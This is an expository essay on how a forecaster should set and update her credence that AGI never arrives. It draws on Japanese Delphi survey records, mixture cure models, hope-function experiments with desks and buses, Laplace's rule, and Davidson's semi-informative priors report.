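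The 70% depends heavily on counting partial successes. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 未来工学研究所, 2011) reports that about 20 years after each survey, 28% of the topics from the first and 10% of those from the fifth had fully come true. Including partial successes raises the figures to 64% and 68%. For AGI, a forecaster would have to decide whether a system that does most but not all cognitive work counts as a partial success, and her answer could change the base rate severalfold.

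Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, as with the HIV vaccine that experts in 1992 expected by 2003. Successive surveys also pushed back the expected date of a treatment to stop cancer from spreading. But the panels attributed around 30% of the failures in the fourth and fifth surveys to the arrival of an alternative technology. A worldwide digital telephone network, for example, became unnecessary for this reason. Other topics failed because of cost, social obstacles or lack of demand. The failures therefore include things that nobody needed as well as things that engineers could not build.

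Later assessors treated "not realised" as provisional. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covers 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again finds that about 70% had fully or partly come true. It includes 147 topics from the fifth survey that earlier panels had judged unrealised, because some might have come true since.

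The Japanese lists have a great advantage over remembered predictions because they were compiled before the outcomes were known. Turchin's *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future* discusses *The Future That Never Was*, a retrospective of predictions that *Popular Mechanics* printed between 1902 and 1969. The compilers of such a book choose predictions after the outcomes are known, and a prediction of flying cars makes better reading than a correct prediction about plastics. Their selection therefore can't show how often the magazine was wrong. Selection can also favour successes. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) uses the class of "ambitious but feasible" technologies to help forecast AGI's date, but a class defined as feasible can't be used to estimate how often ambitious technologies turn out to be impossible.

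### Letting a class inform a credence

A defender of base rates can accept all of this. The doctor was already making a judgement when treating Anna and Ben as exchangeable. The forecaster can likewise judge how closely AGI resembles other technologies and give their record a corresponding weight in setting her credence.

Statisticians do this with hierarchical models, in which units belong to groups and the groups resemble one another to an extent that the model also describes. Suppose that the average never share across all fields of technology is 30%. In computing, the forecaster has a list of 20 technologies and somehow knows that two will never be built. If she regards AGI as exchangeable with those 20, her credence in "never" is

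(0.3κ + 2) / (κ + 20)

The number κ (kappa) measures how closely the fields resemble one another. In the model, the record of technology in general counts as κ extra cases in computing, 30% of which were never built.

| Similarity of the fields (κ) | Credence that AGI never arrives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 27% |

The more alike the fields are, the further she moves from the 10% in computing towards the general 30%. She can estimate κ from how much the fields differ, and the wide variation Albright found would favour a low value.

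She can then add what she knows about AGI in particular. With κ = 10, her credence is one in six, or odds of 1 to 5. Human brains already do the work in question. Suppose she judges that a fact of this kind is three times as likely to hold for a technology that someone eventually builds as for one that nobody ever builds. Her odds become 1 to 15, and her credence falls to about 6%. She started from the class, but this one judgement moved her credence further than the choice between κ = 1 and κ = 10 did.

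The example makes her task easier by assuming that she knows which two technologies will never be built. In reality, she would have to enter every unbuilt technology as censored and assume a latency distribution for it. If the technologies on the list were proposed recently, the model's results will mostly reflect the opinions she put in.

A forecaster can reasonably treat AGI as exchangeable with the members of a class if, without knowing the outcomes, she would accept the same odds on any of them as on AGI, given only what was known about each technology at some early stage. She probably would not for many of the Japanese topics, which include a storage device that writes a gigabyte per second. She might for a short list of broad, long-standing goals that researchers had announced before anyone knew how to reach them. The list also has to include abandoned goals, and most of the goals on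 it need to be old enough that those still unachieved are not simply late.

Even a good list of technologies covers only the obstacles that its members could have faced. Every technology in these records had its chance while industry and research kept going. If part of the forecaster's 10% stands for a lasting collapse of industry, all unbuilt technologies share that risk, just as the ten laboratories share their status. A collapse would stop AGI, fusion power and everything else still unbuilt at the same time, and the number of past technologies that succeeded without one is weak evidence of how likely it is.

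## How should the credence change as years pass without AGI?

A forecaster's starting credence that AGI never arrives should rise a little with each year that passes without AGI, provided that AGI might have come in that year. This is because a decade without AGI is certain if it never arrives, but only one of the possibilities if it arrives at some date.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. She multiplies her credence in "never" by the probability of the wait if "never" is true, which is 1, and divides the result by the overall probability of the wait. That overall probability is S(t) from the mixture cure model. Her updated credence after t years is therefore

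π_t = π / (π + (1 − π) S_u(t))

Ten years into the earlier example, 550 of the 1,000 patients are still relapse-free, and the 100 who were cured now make up 18% of them. The forecaster with the same curve, who began with a 10% credence in "never", raises it after ten years without AGI to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), which is also 18%.

The calculation is easier in odds. After a period without AGI, the odds that it ever arrives are the starting odds multiplied by S_u, the probability of waiting at least that long if AGI does eventually arrive. The forecaster starts at 9 to 1 in favour of arrival, and S_u halves every ten years, so her odds fall to 4.5 to 1 after ten years and 2.25 to 1 after twenty.

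Her hazard for AGI changes too. There is a hazard only if AGI is going to arrive, so she multiplies the hazard in that case, h_u(t), by her current credence that it will:

overall hazard = (1 − π_t) h_u(t)

| Years without AGI | Credence that AGI never arrives | Yearly hazard | Chance of AGI within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 5.7% | 41% |
| 20 | 31% | 4.8% | 35% |
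| 40 | 64% | 2.5% | 18% |

How fast the credence rises depends on when she expected AGI. Someone who also starts at 10%, but is sure that AGI can't come in the next 30 years, will still be at 10% after 20 years, because she didn't expect AGI by then. Someone who starts at 10% and thinks that, if AGI ever arrives, the probability that it is still to come halves every two years will be at 78% after ten years. It seems odd that the person who expected AGI soonest should become the most confident of the three that it will never arrive. She could more reasonably decide that she was wrong about the timing, and the formula allows for this if she spreads her credence over several latency distributions from the start. S_u(t) is then the average of their survival functions, weighted by how likely she thinks each distribution is given that AGI arrives.

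A forecaster can easily count the same years twice. After ten years, the forecaster in the table has a credence of 18%. To find her credence after 20 years, she can start again from 10% and use S_u(20) = 0.25, or start from 18% and use only the second decade, in which S_u falls by half. Both give 31%. If she starts from 18% and uses 0.25, she gets 47%, because she has counted the first decade again. Someone who forms a credence today, knowing that researchers have worked on AI since the 1950s, has already taken those decades into account and should count only the years from now on.

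The formula also assumes that she learns nothing except that AGI has not arrived. If she also sees evidence that is twice as likely if AGI will eventually arrive as if it never will, that evidence exactly cancels the effect of ten years without AGI, and her credence stays at 10%.

### Patients leave the group, but AGI does not

The cured patients went from 10% to 18% of the relapse-free group because 450 other people left it. Nobody became cured during those ten years, so the cure fraction is still 100 out of 1,000, and a doctor who announced that the operation now cures 18% of patients would be wrong. By contrast, no group shrank while the forecaster waited for AGI. Her credence that AGI will never arrive rose because she learned that it had not arrived yet.

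If a batch of machine parts contains parts with different but constant failure rates, the failure rate of the batch falls over time even though no part becomes sturdier. Reliability engineers have explained this in two ways. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, explains it by selection, since the weak parts fail first. Barlow (1985), in *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, explains it by learning. An engineer who doesn't know a part's failure rate should become more confident that it is low the longer the part keeps working, so the rate she expects falls. Only Barlow's explanation carries over to AGI, because it works for a single part and doesn't need a batch.

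Barlow's result holds for any prior distribution over the failure rate, including one that gives no credence to a rate of zero. A forecaster who is certain that AGI will arrive, but unsure how high the yearly hazard is, will therefore also lower her estimate of it as years pass without AGI. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of a first success after a run of failures, is an example. So a falling hazard doesn't show that a forecaster gives any credence to "never".

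Selection can mislead people who infer how individuals change from how a group changes. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. There could be two kinds of prisoner, the reformed and the incorrigible, whose individual hazards never change, even though each prisoner may seem to be growing less likely to reoffend. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) gives the same warning about clinical trials in which an undiscovered genetic risk factor divides the patients.

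*Rescheduled, not redefined* (2026), a paper on mortality in old age, points out that selection could make a group's hazard fall while the hazard of every individual rises. Learning can have the same effect on a forecaster's hazard. She may believe that, if AGI is possible, researchers get closer to it every year, so h_u(t) is rising. Her overall hazard can still fall if her doubts about whether AGI is possible grow faster. She could then give a lower figure for next year without thinking that progress has slowed.

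The forecaster's update can also be described as selection over possible histories. She can imagine 1,000 histories of the future, 100 of them without AGI, and cross out each one in which AGI should have arrived by now. After ten years, 550 are left, and 18% of them never contain AGI. This arithmetic works, but unlike the 100 cured patients, the 100 histories without AGI are there only because she began with a credence of 10%. Another forecaster who began at 40%, with the same latency distribution, would reach 57% after ten years. Her yearly hazard would then be 3.0%, against 5.7% for the first forecaster. Both have watched the same ten years, and they cannot tell from those years which starting credence was better.

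### Why she can't expect the credence to rise

The forecaster would be wrong to raise her credence in "never" now just because each uneventful year will push it up. She has a 55% chance of reaching year ten without AGI, in which case her credence will be 18.2%, and a 45% chance of seeing AGI arrive before then, in which case it will drop to zero. Her expected credence is therefore 0.55 × 18.2% + 0.45 × 0, or 10%, which is the same as her credence today.

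For any date and any latency distribution, a forecaster's expected future credence in "never" equals her present credence, π. The denominator of the updating formula is S(t), the probability that AGI has not arrived by time t, so her credence in that case is π_t = π / S(t). Her credence is zero if AGI has arrived, so its expected value is S(t) × π_t = π. Statisticians call a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value a martingale. If her credence were not a martingale, she could expect, by her own estimate, to lose money. For example, if she sold a ticket on "never" for ten cents today while expecting it to be worth twelve cents to her on average next year, she would be selling it too cheaply.

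Over the first year, there is a 94% chance that her credence rises from 10% to 10.6% and a 6% chance that it falls to zero. So she should expect to become slightly more sceptical in most years. This does not mean that her present credence is too low, because the small chance of a large fall balances the large chance of a small rise.

For the same reason, she can reasonably reach a high credence in "never" and still be wrong. Her credence reaches 50% if AGI has not arrived after about 32 years. At the outset, she gives a 20% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then, made up of 10% that it never arrives and 10% that it arrives later. If 1,000 patients follow the same curve, 200 are relapse-free at that point, and half of those will relapse later.

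The date by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived also moves. At the start, it is just under 12 years away. After ten years without AGI, it is nearly 14 years away, and after 20 years it is more than 18 years away. From year 32 on, there is no such date, because "never" has become the more likely outcome. Her date should recede like this even though she never changes her method or assumptions. Critics often complain that technology forecasters' dates keep receding, which is a fair criticism of someone who said at the start that the date was nearly certain.

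### The letter in the desk

Searching for a lost object has the same structure as waiting for an event that may never come. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied how people reason about such searches. In their main problem, you are looking for a letter that your assistant has an 80% chance of having put in your desk. The desk has eight drawers, and if the letter is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of them. You open the drawers one at a time and find nothing.

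There are two things to ask after each empty drawer: how likely is it that the letter is in the desk at all, and how likely is it that the letter is in the next drawer? For a desk with n drawers and an initial probability L₀ that the letter is in one of them, the answers after i empty drawers are

L_i = (n − i) L₀ / (n − i L₀)

N_i = L₀ / (n − i L₀)

L_i is the probability that the letter is in the desk, and N_i is the probability that it is in the next drawer. The first formula is the updating formula in another form, with π as the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere, S_u as the share of drawers still unopened, and L_i equal to 1 − π_t.

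One student got the answers without either formula. Each drawer has a 10% chance of holding the letter, so the 20% chance that it is elsewhere can be treated as two more drawers, which makes ten equally likely places. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six places are left, four of them in the desk, so the letter is in the desk with probability 4/6 and in the next drawer with probability 1/6.

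| Empty drawers | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/5 (80%) | 1/10 (10%) |
| 1 | 7/9 (78%) | 1/9 (11%) |
| 4 | 2/3 (67%) | 1/6 (17%) |
| 7 | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |

By the time only one drawer is left to open, the probability that the letter is in the desk has fallen, while the probability that it is in the next drawer has more than tripled. The two are then equal, because the letter can't be anywhere else in the desk.

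A searcher's overall hope falls only if she has some doubt to begin with. Falk and colleagues use a story in which Sherlock Holmes is certain that a pearl is hidden in one of six plaster busts. As one bust after another breaks without revealing the pearl, his overall hope stays at 100%, and his hope for the next bust rises from one in six to certainty.

Another story, from a novel by Graham Greene, shows a mistake that is just as easy to make about AGI. Dr Fischer invites six guests to pull a cracker each from a barrel, and tells them that one cracker may contain a bomb. Mrs Montgomery pushes forward to go first, saying that the odds will never be as good again. If there is a 50% chance that the bomb exists, her risk is 1/12, and the sixth guest's risk is 1/7 once five crackers have proved harmless. But the sixth guest faces that risk only if nobody before him has set off the bomb. Before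 the game starts, his chance of setting it off is also 1/12, so Mrs Montgomery gains nothing by going first. A forecaster likewise has to distinguish today's estimate of the chance that AGI arrives in a given decade from the chance if that decade begins without AGI. In the earlier table, the forecaster's estimate today for AGI arriving between year 10 and year 20 is 22.5%. If AGI has not arrived by year 10, the estimate for the same decade will be 41%.

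### When does hope for the next year rise?

Her hope for the next decade fell as she waited, from 45% to 41% and then to 35%, whereas hope for the next drawer rose. The overall hazard can also be written as

(1 − π) f_u(t) / S(t)

The numerator is the probability density the forecaster originally placed on time t, and the denominator, S(t), is the probability of reaching t without AGI. In the desk example, the ratio rises because each unopened drawer keeps its original 10% while the remaining probability shrinks from 100% to 90%, 80% and so on. For the forecaster, the density halves every ten years, but S(t) falls more slowly since it includes the fixed 10% for "never", so the ratio falls.

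The pattern in the desk therefore appears when the latency distribution is spread evenly up to a known end, or more generally when the density falls proportionally more slowly than S(t). If the hazard h_u(t) is constant or falling, both hopes fall. Falk and colleagues describe a version of the desk in which this happens. A professor forgets which drawers she has already opened, so she picks one of the eight at random each time. After seven failures, the probability that the letter is in the desk is 61%, compared with 33% for a methodical searcher. Her hope of finding it in the next drawer has fallen from 10% to 7.6%.

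A hazard that rises gradually and without a known end gives a mixture of the two. Vaupel and Yashin consider a group in which 5% are immune and everyone else has a hazard of 0.002 times the time elapsed. The group's hazard rises to 0.064 at about time 44, then drops to about 0.01 by time 75. They suggest that this could explain why divorce rates rise and then fall over the course of a marriage. If some couples would never divorce and the risk for the rest kept growing, the overall rate could peak after a few years even though no couple's own risk peaked then. The eventual decline is typical of cases without a deadline, because the density goes to zero but S(t) can't fall below π.

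A forecaster who believes that researchers have a short list of possible approaches, and that one of them will work if any does, is like the methodical searcher. Each failed approach makes her more doubtful that AGI will ever arrive but more hopeful about the next approach. If she spreads her 90% credence in AGI evenly over the next 40 years, her chance of AGI in the first year is 2.25%. After 39 years without it, her credence in "never" is 82%, but her chance for the final year is 18%, eight times what it was at the start. If AGI still hasn't come a year later, she must be certain that it never will. Few people would accept that, which suggests that they don't believe in a deadline or a complete list of approaches. Without either, they should expect both the chance that AGI ever arrives and the chance that it arrives in the next year to fall sooner or later.

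Falk and colleagues note that the decision to stop searching depends on the costs and benefits of continuing as well as on hope of success. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher who chooses among several projects, only one of which can lead to success. If the search is worth starting, the optimal choice is to continue until the innovation is found, even though there is a positive probability that this never happens. So a researcher in their model who is still searching after many years need not be confident of success.

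### What people answer

Falk and colleagues gave the desk problem, and an equivalent one about a bus, to 36 psychology undergraduates in Massachusetts and 25 pupils in their last year of high school. In the bus problem, you arrive at a stop at 11:30 at night and decide to wait until midnight. Buses run every half hour, but only 60% of routes run this late and you don't know whether yours is one of them. If your bus is running, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. As you wait without seeing it, the probability that it will come by midnight falls from 60% to 5/9 after five minutes, 3/7 after 15 and 1/5 after 25. At the same times, the probability that it will come in the next five minutes rises from 1/10 to 1/9, 1/7 and 1/5.

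Each student answered a question about overall hope in one story and a question about the next step in the other. One question asked for numbers and the other only for the direction of change. Of the 61 students, 35 correctly answered that the overall hope falls and 27 that the hope for the next step rises, but only 12 got both right. None gave a correct set of three numbers. In an earlier pilot, eight of 42 law students in Jerusalem got both directions right, about the same proportion.

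Most wrong answers came from keeping a probability fixed. On 43 of the 122 answer sheets, the overall probability stayed the same, for example at 80% for the desk no matter how many drawers were empty. On another 38, the probability for each drawer or interval stayed the same. A student who makes this second mistake with the desk subtracts ten percentage points for each empty drawer and ends at 10%, but the right answer is 33%.

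A student outside this group came up with the method of counting ten equally likely places, and the researchers built a new version of the problem on it. The desk now has ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter is certainly in one of the ten. The numbers are the same as before. Of 54 students from the same kinds of schools and courses, 18 solved this version, but none of the 54 solved the bus problem they all tried next. In a larger test in Jerusalem, 109 students answered both questions about the locked drawers. Forty-eight were right about the overall hope and 73 about the next drawer. Again, nobody solved the bus problem that followed, although 68 had just answered the matching desk question correctly.

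The researchers suggest that the two locked drawers help because they extend the row of drawers the student is already searching. The bus problem has no such extension, since the 40% stands for routes that have stopped running, not for later arrival times. To make the problems match, a student would have to imagine a bus that is sure to come between 11:30 and 12:20, and a tourist who gives up at midnight. An AGI forecaster also has to imagine her own equivalent of the locked drawers, because "never" is not a later decade.

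### Is the probability a property of the desk?

Falk and colleagues say that many students gave constant answers because they treated the 80% as a feature of the desk, like its colour or size, when it was a measure of their own knowledge. Opening drawers doesn't change a desk's colour, so these students saw no reason to change the number. Some of their explanations fit this account very well. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others compared the search to a lottery or to the sex of successive babies. All of them had taken some statistics, and they had probably learned that past coin tosses don't affect the next one and applied that lesson where it doesn't belong.

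Other results fit less well. The students who subtracted ten points per drawer did lower their probability that the letter was in the desk, but by too much. They knew that an empty drawer was evidence, but they failed to share out the probability of the empty drawers among all the remaining places, including those outside the desk. The locked drawers also raised the share of correct answers from none to a third among similar students. A picture of two extra drawers makes the sum much easier, but it doesn't obviously change anyone's view of what probability is. Falk and colleagues themselves say that holding one number constant simplifies the problem.

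Teigen and Keren (2007), in *Waiting for the bus*, found that people had similar difficulty with 16 versions of a simpler task. A bus leaves early on 10% of days and is more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. Either he has missed the bus or it is more than ten minutes late. These were equally likely to begin with, so his chance of catching it is now 50%. Most people said 10% or 90%. According to Teigen and Keren, people have trouble replacing three categories with two after the middle one has been ruled out, and then making the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The students who subtracted ten points per drawer failed at the same step.

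The belief in a fixed property probably explains why some students wouldn't move from 80%, and trouble with the arithmetic explains many of the other answers. We can't tell from the experiments how many students belong to each group, because those who keep the number constant on principle write the same answer as those who do it to save effort. Later experimenters could separate the groups by asking students to bet. A student who really thinks the letter still has an 80% chance of being in the desk after seven empty drawers should be willing to bet four dollars against one that it is in the last drawer.

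The population shares in these problems do stay fixed. However long the tourist waits, 60% of the city's routes still run late, just as 100 of the 1,000 patients were cured from the start. A student who keeps answering 60% has given the correct share of routes, but the question was about one bus. A forecaster who still says 10% after 20 years without AGI may have offsetting evidence, such as signs of progress. If she has none, she can't defend her figure as the student could, because it was never a share of a population.

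## How much prior weight should "AGI is impossible" get, and how much does it matter?

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to revise her credence that AGI never arrives, but she has to choose the starting figure herself. If she starts at exactly zero, she will stay there, because updating multiplies her credence and zero times anything is zero. She may start at zero without noticing, because the best-known formula for the chance of something that has never happened assumes a starting credence of zero that it never will.

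### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and regarded every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then

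(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For AGI, each year of research can count as a trial. None has succeeded so far, so after n years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). After 70 years, that is 1/72, or 1.4%.

Under Laplace's rule, which starts with a uniform prior over p, the initial probability of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − p)^n over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). That is 1/11 for ten years and 1/71 for 70 years, and it approaches zero as n grows. A forecaster who uses the rule is therefore certain from the start that AGI will arrive eventually, because the uniform prior is continuous and gives zero probability to p = 0. Each failure makes her more confident that p is small, but even a small constant chance eventually produces a success.

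After n failures, the probability that the next N trials also fail is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). After 70 years without AGI, this gives a 50% chance of another 71 years without it, but only a 6.6% chance of another thousand. In 1918, the philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out that this formula is awkward for science, because it makes a law very improbable if the law covers vastly more cases than scientists have examined, however many that is.

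### A lump of probability on the law

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys took up the problem in a series of papers from 1919 to 1923. They argued that general laws can't start with zero probability, because scientists become confident of them after a limited number of observations. They proposed putting a separate lump of probability on a law holding without exception and spreading the rest over the other possibilities.

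In this case the "law" is that no year ever brings AGI. If the lump is π and the rest of the forecaster's credence follows Laplace's uniform prior, she has a mixture cure model with S_u(n) = 1/(n + 1). After n failed years, her credence in "never" is

π_n = π(n + 1) / (1 + πn)

A 10% prior probability that AGI is impossible grows to 55% after ten years without AGI and 89% after 70. Even a prior of one in a million would reach about 50% after a million failures.

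In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap tried to derive from logic alone how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. His preferred measure, c*, also gives a universal law in an infinite universe a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. Carnap accepted this, arguing that an engineer who relies on a law of physics only needs it to hold for the bridge he is building. He therefore proposed judging a law by the probability that the next case obeys it, which can be close to 1 even if the law's own probability is zero.

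Karl Popper agreed with Carnap that universal laws have zero probability, but took this as a reason to deny that science works by making theories probable. In the 1960s, Jaakko Hintikka constructed systems similar to Carnap's that give universal laws positive probabilities. So Carnap's zero came from the starting probabilities he chose, not from logic alone.

To put the disagreement in terms of yearly chances, let h_n be the chance of a first success in the year after n failures. The probability that no success ever comes is the product of all the terms (1 − h_n), which is above zero only if the h_n have a finite sum. Under Laplace's rule, the h_n are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If 10% of the prior goes to "never" and the rest follows Laplace's rule, the h_n eventually shrink like 9/n², so their sum is finite, and the product is exactly 0.10. Anyone who gives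 a positive probability to a law, such as "AGI never arrives", must therefore expect an exception with a chance that falls quickly as failures accumulate.

The prior weight on "AGI is impossible" affects forecasts for near dates too, so Carnap's advice may not suit even someone who only cares whether AGI arrives by 2050. After 70 years without success, Laplace's rule gives a 12% chance of AGI in the next ten years. Giving "impossible" a 10% prior lowers that chance to 1.4%.

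### Trials since 1956

Davidson's 2021 report, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, starts from Laplace's rule and ends by giving some prior probability to "AGI is impossible". He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, usually taken as the start of AI research. Each year she hears how much researchers have put into AI and whether they have built AGI, but nothing about what their systems can do. He asks what she should have believed about AGI at the end of 2020, after 64 years without it.

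Laplace's rule would give a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. It would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Those early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. With monthly trials instead of yearly ones, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

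The choice of time unit matters just as much for the credence that AGI will never arrive. Someone who starts with a 10% credence in "never" and uses Laplace's rule for the rest reaches 89% after 70 yearly failures. If she counts the same period as 840 monthly failures, she reaches 99%.

To avoid these problems, Davidson replaces the uniform prior with a more flexible one, the Beta distribution. Here it describes the yearly chance of success, p, if AGI is possible. Two inputs fix its shape. The first-trial probability, written 1/m, is the chance that the first year succeeds. It reflects how hard AGI looked before anyone tried. The number of virtual successes, α, controls how fast the estimate of p falls as failures accumulate. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

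1 / (m + n/α)

Laplace's rule is the case m = 2 and α = 1. Davidson prefers values of α between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1. He chooses the first-trial probability so that the chance of AGI over some longer period, such as 20 years, looks reasonable. Switching from yearly to monthly trials then makes almost no difference, because each month gets a smaller chance.

The resulting distribution for the date of AGI is called beta-geometric. With α = 1, the probability that the first n trials all fail is

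S_u(n) = (m − 1) / (m − 1 + n)

With m = 300, the chance of AGI reaches 50% after 299 years, and AGI has a 3% chance of taking more than 10,000 years. The probability that AGI has not arrived approaches zero as time passes, so the model by itself assigns no credence to "never". Davidson notes that with α = 1 the model is mathematically equivalent to Carnap's c*. To allow for "never", he has to put a lump of prior probability on it, of the kind that Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed.

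He chooses the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with other goals. Scientific fields often reach ambitious goals within decades, so he wants at least a 5% chance of success in the first 50 years, which requires a first-trial probability of about 1/1000 or more. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, and he counts only two such changes, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. After allowing for faster technological progress in modern times, he takes this as a reason to keep the probability at or below 1/100. His central figure is 1/300. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks others could reasonably choose numbers that differ from his by a factor of three or more.

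### Updating the weights on rival models

Since the inputs are so uncertain, Davidson gives weights to several models and updates the weights according to how well each predicted the failures. One of these models is "AGI is impossible", which gives every failure a probability of 1.

At first he thought updating the weights was optional, but he changed his mind after working through an example with a red button. In the example, Alex is 50% confident that each press has an even chance of making a sound, and 50% confident that the button is dead. If he never updates these weights, he gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound. His chance of hearing at least one sound in three presses is then 58%, even though he is 50% confident that the button can't make any. If he updates, he is two-thirds confident that the button is dead after one silent press and 80% confident after two. His chance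 of hearing a sound in three presses is then 44%, which is consistent with his initial weights.

Davidson applied the same procedure to a starting weight of 20% on "AGI is impossible", with the other 80% on a single first-trial probability:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 with no weight on impossibility | Chance of AGI by 2036 with 20% starting weight | Weight on impossibility by 2020 |
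|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/200 | 5.7% | 4.3% | 25% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/20 | 16% | 7.7% | 52% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

In the last row, m = 10. If AGI is possible, the chance of 64 failures is 9/73, or 12.3%. The starting weight of 80% on AGI being possible shrinks to 0.8 × 0.123 = 0.099, while the 20% on impossibility stays at 0.2. The new weight on impossibility is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.099), or 67%.

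As in the earlier examples, the weight on impossibility rises most for those who expected AGI soonest. The middle columns also show that expecting AGI to be easy doesn't always lead to a higher forecast. With a 20% starting weight on impossibility, a first-trial probability of 1/10 gives a lower chance of AGI by 2036 than 1/100 does.

Changing the definition of a trial has a similar effect. In some of Davidson's models, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers or in the computation used to train the largest AI system. Both have grown quickly, so more trials have failed than if he had counted years. With a central growth rate for researchers, the 20% weight rises to 28% by 2020. In a computation-based model with high-end assumptions, it rises to 50%. In another computation-based model, it rises only to 22%, because the model excludes failures from before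 developers used roughly as much computation as running a human brain for a couple of weeks would take, a level they reached only recently.

### After 70 failed years

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed trials since 1956. The next table shows what a 10% prior weight on impossibility would become after those trials. All cases assume one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Chance of 70 failures if AGI is possible | Credence that AGI is impossible | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
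|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 93% | 10.6% | 0.8% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 12.1% | 2.3% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| 1/10 | 11% | 49% | 5.7% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 89% | 1.4% |

The same starting weight ends up anywhere from about 11% to 89%, depending only on the latency distribution. The Laplacean forecaster was the most optimistic of the five in 1956, but now gives AGI a lower chance of arriving in the next ten years than every other forecaster except the most cautious.

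The shape of the latency distribution matters as well as its first-trial probability. The Jeffreys prior, another supposedly uninformative prior that statisticians often use, has half a virtual success. Like Laplace's, it gives the first trial a 50% chance, but it puts more credence on values of p very close to 0. A long run of failures is therefore less surprising, and a 10% lump grows to 62% after 70 years instead of 89%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the lump grows to 12% whether the prior has one virtual success or half of one.

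The update toward impossibility is smaller if a forecaster spreads her credence over several latency distributions. Suppose she starts with 20% on impossibility and divides the other 80% equally among first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020, her credence in impossibility is 31%. It would have been 67% if she had put the whole 80% on 1/10. The failures lower her credence in the 1/10 model, but much of that lost credence goes to the models in which AGI is possible but slow to arrive.

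### Can an update be too large?

Davidson calls the updates at the bottom of his table "implausibly large". He thinks they count heavily against any first-trial probability above 1/20, and slightly against any above 1/100.

This argument starts from the judgement that 64 years of failure shouldn't make anyone 67% confident that AGI is impossible, and concludes that the assumptions behind the 67% must be wrong. That is a legitimate way to test a prior. A formula links the starting weight, the latency distribution and the later credence, so a firm opinion about one of them limits the other two. But the formula doesn't show which assumption to give up. A forecaster could keep the first-trial probability of 1/10 and cut her starting weight on impossibility from 20% to 5%, which would bring her credence in impossibility to 30% by 2020. She could also spread her credence over several first-trial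 probabilities, as in the example above.

A more serious worry is that the judgement may draw on evidence the isolated observer doesn't have. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, she was 88% confident that AGI would arrive by 2020 if it was possible. It didn't, and she has heard nothing about progress since, so two-to-one odds on impossibility don't seem unreasonable for her. Someone who finds those odds absurd may be thinking of what AI systems can already do. That is good evidence against impossibility, but Davidson deliberately left it out of the model. He also says that a model's initial weight shouldn't reflect the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020. Rejecting a first-trial probability because of what it implies once that fact is taken into account comes close to breaking this rule.

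He can avoid the problem by putting the question to someone in 1956: if 64 years pass without AGI, and you learn nothing else, how confident will you be that it is impossible? An answer given then can't depend on later news. But this approach requires people to have reliable intuitions about an unusual hypothetical, and the experiments with desks and buses give little reason to expect that they do.

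Davidson has a better argument against high first-trial probabilities. A value of 1/10 means even odds of AGI within nine years of the first attempt, and large research projects seldom finish so soon. This objection doesn't depend on what happened after 1956 or on any weight for impossibility. But it might not have persuaded everyone at the time. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A first-trial probability of 1/20 gives even odds of AGI over about that period. A forecaster who shared Simon's optimism but initially gave impossibility a 20% weight would have raised that weight to 52% by 2020, unless she had also allowed for him being wrong about the timing.

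### Objections to the model

Most of the criticism has been about treating research as a series of trials. Epoch AI later published an illustrated guide to the report, *Grokking semi-informative priors*, which describes each calendar year as an attempt with a constant chance of success. One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the framework "useless" and objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone one whose probability governs all later ones.

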